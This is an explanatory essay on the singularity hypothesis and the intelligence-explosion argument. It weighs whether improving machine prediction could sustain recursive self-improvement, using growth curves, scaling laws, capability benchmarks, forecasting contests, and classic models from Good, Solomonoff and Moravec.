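# Could rapidly improving machine prediction cause an intelligence explosion? The case for and against the singularity hypothesis

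## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve itself will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In this process, called an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one, and does so faster than the generation before. For decades this was speculation about machines that nobody could build. Economists now try to test it with data because there are signs that AI systems speed up AI research, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

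Today's AI systems learn largely by predicting. A language model, for instance, gains much of its ability by repeatedly guessing the next word of a text while a training program corrects its errors. The question is whether machines that predict better would help build still better predictors, and whether that feedback loop could keep accelerating.

Machine anticipation, or machine prediction, means a machine's ability to predict what it has not yet seen, such as the next observation, the result of an action, or the outcome of an experiment. The phrase is not a technical term. The computer scientist Michael Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, treats anticipation as predictive modelling, done partly by the designer while building a system and partly by the system while it runs. Nadin (2021), in *Foresight AND Hindsight*, defines anticipation more strictly. For Nadin, prediction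 finds out something about the future, while anticipation means acting in the process of change, which a computation without agency cannot do. The argument about an intelligence explosion requires only the ability to predict, not anticipation in Nadin's sense.

### The parts of the hypothesis

The statistician I. J. Good gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good had already written of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, but his reasoning does not depend on that date.

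Good's reasoning contains at least three claims, and a person can accept the earlier ones without the later.

The first claim is that machines improve themselves, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. In the weak sense, this means that AI contributes to the development of better AI, whether or not people still take part. That is hardly disputed. Most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and AI has done so for a long time.

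The second claim is that the improvement speeds up. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who defends the hypothesis, compared the process to nuclear fission. A chain reaction runs away only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event of similar size. If each improvement in an AI system leads to 0.9 further improvements, the first yields ten in all, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out even though the machine improved itself at every step.

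Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with the loop, such as AI companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

The third claim is that the process carries machines far beyond human ability. Progress can accelerate and still stop well short of that. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of its own machinery until little room for improvement remains. For example, if a piece of low-level code already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Acceleration can also stay narrow. AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms and at other easily checked tasks, while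 the broad capabilities that the wider economy needs lag behind.

The third claim could hold without the other two. Human engineers might build a machine far more able than themselves through many years of steady work, which would matter enormously but would not be an intelligence explosion.

### Three ideas that share a name

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The word entered discussions of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and the passage does not mention intelligent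 machines.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce minds greater than human ones, whether in computers, in networks or in enhanced people. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". This singularity is a horizon, because people living before it cannot foresee what comes after it. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it does.

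In Vinge's account, better prediction by machines also helps drive the change that makes people's predictions fail. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection tries things out in the world. People can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such simulations even faster.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term "singularity" in yet another sense. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that technological change has accelerated throughout history and will continue to. He estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The singularity is the period when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves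 in ever shorter cycles, but he treats this as the continuation of a very old trend. He also expects growth to stay finite and people to merge with their technology.

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky explains how the three ideas relate. Their modest forms support one another: technological change speeds up further change, smarter minds would make the future strange, and smarter minds could make still smarter ones. But their strong forms conflict. If technology follows a curve smooth enough to date future inventions, then the future after superhuman AI is at least partly predictable, which contradicts Vinge's horizon. And if machines take over research at electronic speed, progress should outpace that curve. People still confuse these ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping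 point. That is much closer to Kurzweil's view than to the singularity hypothesis, which is Good's idea.

### The shapes of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a growth curve. The quantities in this table all start at 1 and reach 1.1 after one year.

| Year | Linear (adds 0.1 a year) | Exponential (grows 10% a year) | Hyperbolic (11 divided by 11 minus the year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
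| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.59 | 11 |
| 10.9 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 110 |
| 11 | 2.1 | 2.85 | no finite value |
| 50 | 6 | 117 | – |
| 100 | 11 | 13,781 | – |

The linear quantity takes 10 years to double, then 20 to double again, then 40. The exponential one doubles every 7.3 years. The hyperbolic one takes 5.5 years to double, then 2.75, then about 1.4. Each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 11 years.

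In each curve, the speed of growth depends differently on the level already reached. Linear growth has the same speed at every level. Doubling the level doubles the speed in exponential growth and quadruples it in hyperbolic growth. Economists express this relationship as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. The elasticity of speed to level is 0 for the linear curve, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the hyperbolic. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration occurs when this elasticity, measured with outside inputs held fixed, exceeds 1.

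Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held forever. The hyperbolic curve is both. Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, is super-exponential but not singular, because its value is finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for singular growth, a narrower meaning than Good's. No real machine will have infinite ability, so a model that gives infinity at some date must stop applying by then.

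It is hard to tell exponential from hyperbolic growth using early data. In the table, the two quantities differ by about 14% after five years, a gap that noisy measurements can easily hide.

### Training, compute and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train a model by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. This takes computing power, or compute. Developers also use compute to run finished models and to experiment with new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

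A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves. One simple yardstick is the average error in predicting text of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match that error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months.

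Estimates of how fast efficiency grows depend on what is counted. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including 3-fold a year for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all the methods that go into a model. Over three years, a 3-fold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold and a 10-fold gain to 1,000-fold. In another of these estimates, efficiency grows faster for the largest models than for small ones. If so, no single rate describes the growth for all models.

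### Two measures of ability

Matching GPT-2 more cheaply is some way from being able to do research. Two measures of ability itself are in common use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI system six times on every task, then fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for each human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

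A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes in a fraction of that time. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In the first version of METR's data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

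The newest values are the least certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

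Researchers disagree about how far the measure carries over to ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that AI does worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) draws on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The ECI is useful for comparing models and is broader than the time horizon, but its points are less familiar units than hours of work. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. From February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

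Whether AI progress seems to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly. Even on one scale, equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. The statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

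### The main positions

Good and Yudkowsky believe that self-improvement will run away, and the research organisation Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, urges the world to get ready. Doubters expect the loop to slow. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note that past technologies sped up and then levelled off, and Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain researcher, argues that limits on the size and speed of computers rule out a singularity. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, expect very fast change without a sudden break. Hanson foresees a gradual process spread across many actors. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

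## How better prediction could feed on itself

All of these positions must address the premise that better prediction makes a machine better at building machines. The boldest defence is that intelligence largely consists of prediction. If so, better prediction would improve every skill, including AI research.

### An ideal predictor

The cleanest version of this case comes from theory. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 also published an early growth model of self-improving AI, described a way to predict any sequence of observations written as 0s and 1s. Solomonoff induction works like this:

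1. Take a general-purpose computer and consider every program that could run on it. Each program is a hypothesis about what produces the data.
2. Give a program that is n bits long the weight 2^−n. Every extra bit halves the weight, so shorter programs count for more.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
4. Among the programs that remain, add up the weights of those that print 1 next, and do the same for 0. The share of the first sum in the total is the probability of a 1.
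5. When the next symbol arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and repeat.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only three programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other two are 15 bits long and print 010101, after which one prints only 0s and the other only 1s. The short program gets 32 times the weight of each long one. That program and one of the long ones print 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 33/34, or about 97%.

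Let M(x) be the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that 1 follows x is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Solomonoff later proved that if any computable process generates the data, these predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over an endless sequence, come to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total never exceeds 350. The method therefore learns to predict simple processes quickly, without prior knowledge of the subject.

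In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses prediction to choose actions. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. AIXI keeps the programs that fit its history, giving shorter ones more weight, as Solomonoff did. This predictor contains all of AIXI's knowledge of the world, and the rest of the agent searches for the best action. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect up to some horizon, assuming that its later choices will also be the best ones. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and repeats the process.

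Even in theory, though, good prediction does not guarantee good action. The choice of computer in step 1 determines which programs are short. For a predictor that only observes, a poor choice matters less as data come in, but an agent may never collect the data that would correct for it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice can make AIXI almost certain from the start that every unfamiliar action leads to permanent disaster, so it never tries one and never learns whether it was wrong.

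No computer can carry out either method exactly. There are infinitely many programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever stop. No general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will print another symbol either, so step 3 never finishes. Running more programs for longer brings the weights closer to their true values but doesn't show how close they are. AIXI also has to consider possible futures, and with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^40 of them over 20 steps.

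Prediction and search would be enough for a very general kind of intelligence if computing power were unlimited. Experiments will have to show how close a machine with limited computing power can come.

### From the next token to wider abilities

Language models are a rough practical counterpart. Training adjusts a single large network instead of weighing up all programs. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The error for "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after the first three words. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and one of 5% gives 3.0. The average over all tokens in a text is the log-perplexity, or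 pretraining loss.

Although this procedure doesn't explicitly teach grammar or arithmetic, a model that learns them predicts text better because the people who wrote the text used both. For example, the characters after "37 × 48 =" are hard to guess without multiplying. There are far too many such problems to memorize, so a network that learns some method of multiplication will have a lower error than one that has only stored examples.

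Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a machine trained on human writing need not stop at human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist who reports the result of an experiment only has to copy down a measurement, while a model that predicts the number before reading it has to know something about the experiment. Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction well past the level of the writers, though the network may not get that far.

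The best evidence that better prediction gets far is a record of what models could do as their error fell. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on a sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of reasoning written out step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

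This is one company's record on one body of code, and the newer models differ from the older ones in more than their log-perplexity. They also went through far more reinforcement learning, a second kind of training in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Models learn to reason at length and write working code this way. Reinforcement learning gives a language model something like the selection by reward that Hutter added to Solomonoff's predictor.

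In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend at all on the second stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining. OpenAI also concedes that written-out reasoning drastically raises ability without changing perplexity.

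Still, the second stage builds on the first, because if a model never produces a correct solution, there is no success to reinforce. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. It seems that prediction is the foundation of current AI, but that a good part of what makes these systems useful for research comes from the later training and software.

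### The links of the loop

A model that predicts better does more useful research. That research produces better training methods, which developers use to train a model that predicts even better.

A small gain in prediction accuracy can turn a research task that a model usually fails into one that it usually finishes. Research tasks such as writing a program or finding a fault involve many small steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct itself, completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 61% if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time.

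Turning research into better training methods requires testing ideas, which takes compute and time. Pachocki thinks research could suddenly start to yield better methods more readily. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the answers started to arrive one after another. He considers a similar run of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, since researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. The analogy is weakened, as he partly grants, by deep learning's greater reliance on experiment. Researchers have to test a training method in training runs, whereas a mathematician can check a proof on paper.

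Better methods then have to produce a better predictor, which requires training a new model unless developers find ways to improve an existing one without starting again. A large training run can take months, and its length sets a lower limit on the generation time, the time that one round of the loop takes.

In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities, and greater capabilities speed up the discovery of new methods. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1% more efficiency brings 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%. Multiplying the two effects, 1% more efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.3%. Existing methods also affect the search for new ones directly, by making it easier or by using up the easy discoveries. Progress accelerates on its own only if the direct effect and the effect through capabilities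 add up to more than 1% faster discovery for each 1% gain in efficiency.

A training method can be better in two ways. It can improve algorithmic efficiency, letting a model reach the same error with less compute or fewer examples. A laboratory can then train the same model for less money, run more experiments and train successors sooner, but its models are no better at judging what to try. Or the method can let a model predict more accurately than any before it. Such a model can do work that no number of copies of its predecessors could do well, and the laboratory may waste fewer experiments because the model predicts their results better.

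A laboratory can use more efficient training to make its models more accurate. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory can keep its spending constant and train a model that would previously have needed ten times the compute. The gain in accuracy then depends on how much a tenfold increase in compute improves a model's predictions.

### What more compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

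That formula treats all the error as removable by compute. But no reader can predict text perfectly, so the error must have a floor. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models. Their fit implies that the reducible error, the part above the floor, falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and their corrected figures imply an exponent of about 0.18.

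| Estimate | Exponent | Cut in reducible error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 (no floor) | 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.15 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.18 | 34% | about 50 times |

The later estimates look much better for the loop, but they apply only to the error above the floor, which is much smaller than the total. For Chinchilla, the largest model that Hoffmann's group trained, their formula gives a total error of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. Ten times the compute would remove 30% of the remaining 0.25, lowering the total by about 4%.

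These exponents also determine how much a gain in learning efficiency can improve prediction. If the 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 applied equally at every scale, which is doubtful, using all of it to improve accuracy would cut reducible error by 28% with the 2020 exponent and by 63% with the 2022 one.

Recent progress has been faster than the slow curves might suggest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-running investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI's chart plots error against dates. Raschka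 would like to see it plotted against training compute, without which outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. This seemingly small difference compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher.

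Average error also doesn't show where a model has improved. Most tokens are easy to predict, but a few require understanding everything that came before. Suppose 1% of tokens are this hard, and a new model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 10% to 90% on those while staying the same on the rest. The model now usually gets the hard tokens right instead of wrong, but its average error has fallen by only 0.022, which is one year's progress at OpenAI's old pace.

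The floor, which is the error no model can remove, also makes late gains look smaller than they are. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6 (nobody knows the real value), the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the reducible error but only 23% of the total. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller and smaller improvements in perplexity will accompany larger gains in ability.

The small exponents mean that each gain in accuracy takes a large increase in compute. But scaling laws don't tell us how much each gain adds to a model's research ability, and so far people have found that out only by training the next model. The small exponents therefore don't by themselves show that the first link is weak.

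### Forecasting real events

Predicting text is different from predicting events in the world. A direct test of the latter is to ask AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched the best forecasters, because the claims relied on questions whose answers were already known and might have leaked.

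The best-known live test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Half come from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), adjusted for question difficulty. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

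The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, who scored 0.081. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected from this rate that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

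AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which searches for news before it answers, was already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy in November 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same of several systems. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute interpreted the results more as parity than as a lead, because the margins of error overlap.

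The comparison is seriously flawed, however, because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they do best in teams that keep revising. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells such forecasts and so has a commercial interest in defending them.

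Much of the apparent skill of ordinary entries on ForecastBench's market questions comes from the market price. The benchmark shows forecasters this price for each question, so they can copy it, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for testing so many at once, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

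The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having professionals and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them without the bots seeing their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores for six seasons, where zero means that the two teams did equally well.

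| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots gained no ground on the professionals for a year, then closed nearly the whole gap. In February, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI models would not pass the professionals until mid-2027. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, but in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man built the winner in under 150 hours with about $2,000 of computing and data, and beat start-ups that had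 raised more than $15 million. This suggests that most of the skill comes from the underlying general language models, as one would expect if training on text produces a broad ability to predict.

These contests mostly test forecasts of what will happen over the next few months if events take their course. Research more often needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if we change something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute still judged AI to be behind the best people on such questions. AI progress has also been hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and machine, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and by September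 it had done so.

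## The classic argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument passes over the details of the loop. It starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything and works out what such a machine could build. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper that opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon. In numbered steps, it runs like this:

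1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is among the activities at which it surpasses them.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. *(Unstated)* Each gain in intelligence produces a further gain, and these gains stay large enough to carry the series far beyond its starting point.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

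In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains how step 3 leads to a second machine. People designed the first machine, he argues, and that machine can design something better than anything people can design, so it can design something better than itself. This argument has a small gap, because modern machines are built by large teams, and a system that outperforms each member of a team may not outperform the whole team. Running many copies of the system would probably close this gap.

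The larger gap is step 4. Steps 1 to 3 don't determine how much better the second machine is. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If each generation gained 10%, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. Later versions of the argument are mostly attempts to supply step 4.

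### Faster researchers

One attempt relies on speed. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The first ten make the machines 1,024 times as fast, and all the rest take place in the last day and a half.

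This outcome depends on two assumptions, that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that the whole job goes as fast as the thinking does.

| What each doubling takes | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount of thinking | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 50% more thinking than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
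| Twice as much thinking as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Exponential growth |
| The same amount of thinking, plus three months to make the chips | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 … | Doublings never take less than three months |

The last row illustrates a general result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, so any fixed delay in the loop, however short, prevents it. Yudkowsky's essay put the singularity no later than 2021, but he later dropped both the date and the reasoning from hardware trends.

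Chalmers traces the speed argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but the model there is different, and more careful. In it, AI adds to the number of researchers instead of speeding each one up. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let s be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If s = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The model consists of two equations:

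- dc/dt = s·x. Money buys researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = a·c, with a = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the original community, every two years with a community twice that size, and so on.

Together they give dc/dt = s + a(c² − 1)/2. Because c is squared, doubling a large community roughly quadruples its growth, as in a hyperbolic curve. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years if s = 1, 11 years if s = 0.1 and 21.5 years if s = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long. With s = 0.1, the community is about 1.1 times its original size after one year, 1.9 times after five and 12 times after ten, which is very close to the hyperbolic column in the earlier table of growth curves.

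Solomonoff also guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after 40 years. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1.

He did not take the infinity literally, but he expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he could offer only faith, based on the past, that more would be discovered.

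The model also makes the strong assumption that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many there are and however much they have already found. Solomonoff thought this was, if anything, too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share everything they know, while human scientists have to communicate through speech and writing.

### How strong the feedback has to be

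In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how far such assumptions can be weakened before the explosion disappears. He began with the generous assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, an algorithm that needs half the computation and a chip with twice the circuits together give a fourfold gain. This gives V = e^W, where W is the world's knowledge and V is computing power. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, V reaches infinity in a finite time.

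Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. But his model still produced a singularity when he replaced that equation with V = e^√W, and even with V = W², where ten times the knowledge gives only 100 times the computing power. When he made computing power proportional to knowledge (V = W), the model produced exponential growth and no singularity.

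A second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), examines the boundary more closely. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a speed equal to x raised to the power 1 + 1/n. Then x = (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at time t = n. A power of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, a power of 1.1 at time 10 and a power of 1.01 at time 100. The singularity comes later as the power approaches 1, and disappears only when the power is exactly 1. Growth can also fall in a narrow zone between exponential and singular. For example, a speed of x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential.

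*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports a discussion between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge. Kurzweil saw little theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a speed equal to its size raised to a power above 1. He preferred a speed equal to its size times a logarithmic factor, which he could justify because doubling the number of internet users serves twice as many people but makes the network only slightly more valuable to each of them.

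Sandberg concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models. He doesn't think an infinity discredits a model, since theories of gravity also contain infinities. A model can fit well for a long time before other factors dominate, as hyperbolic curves fitted world population until about 1970.

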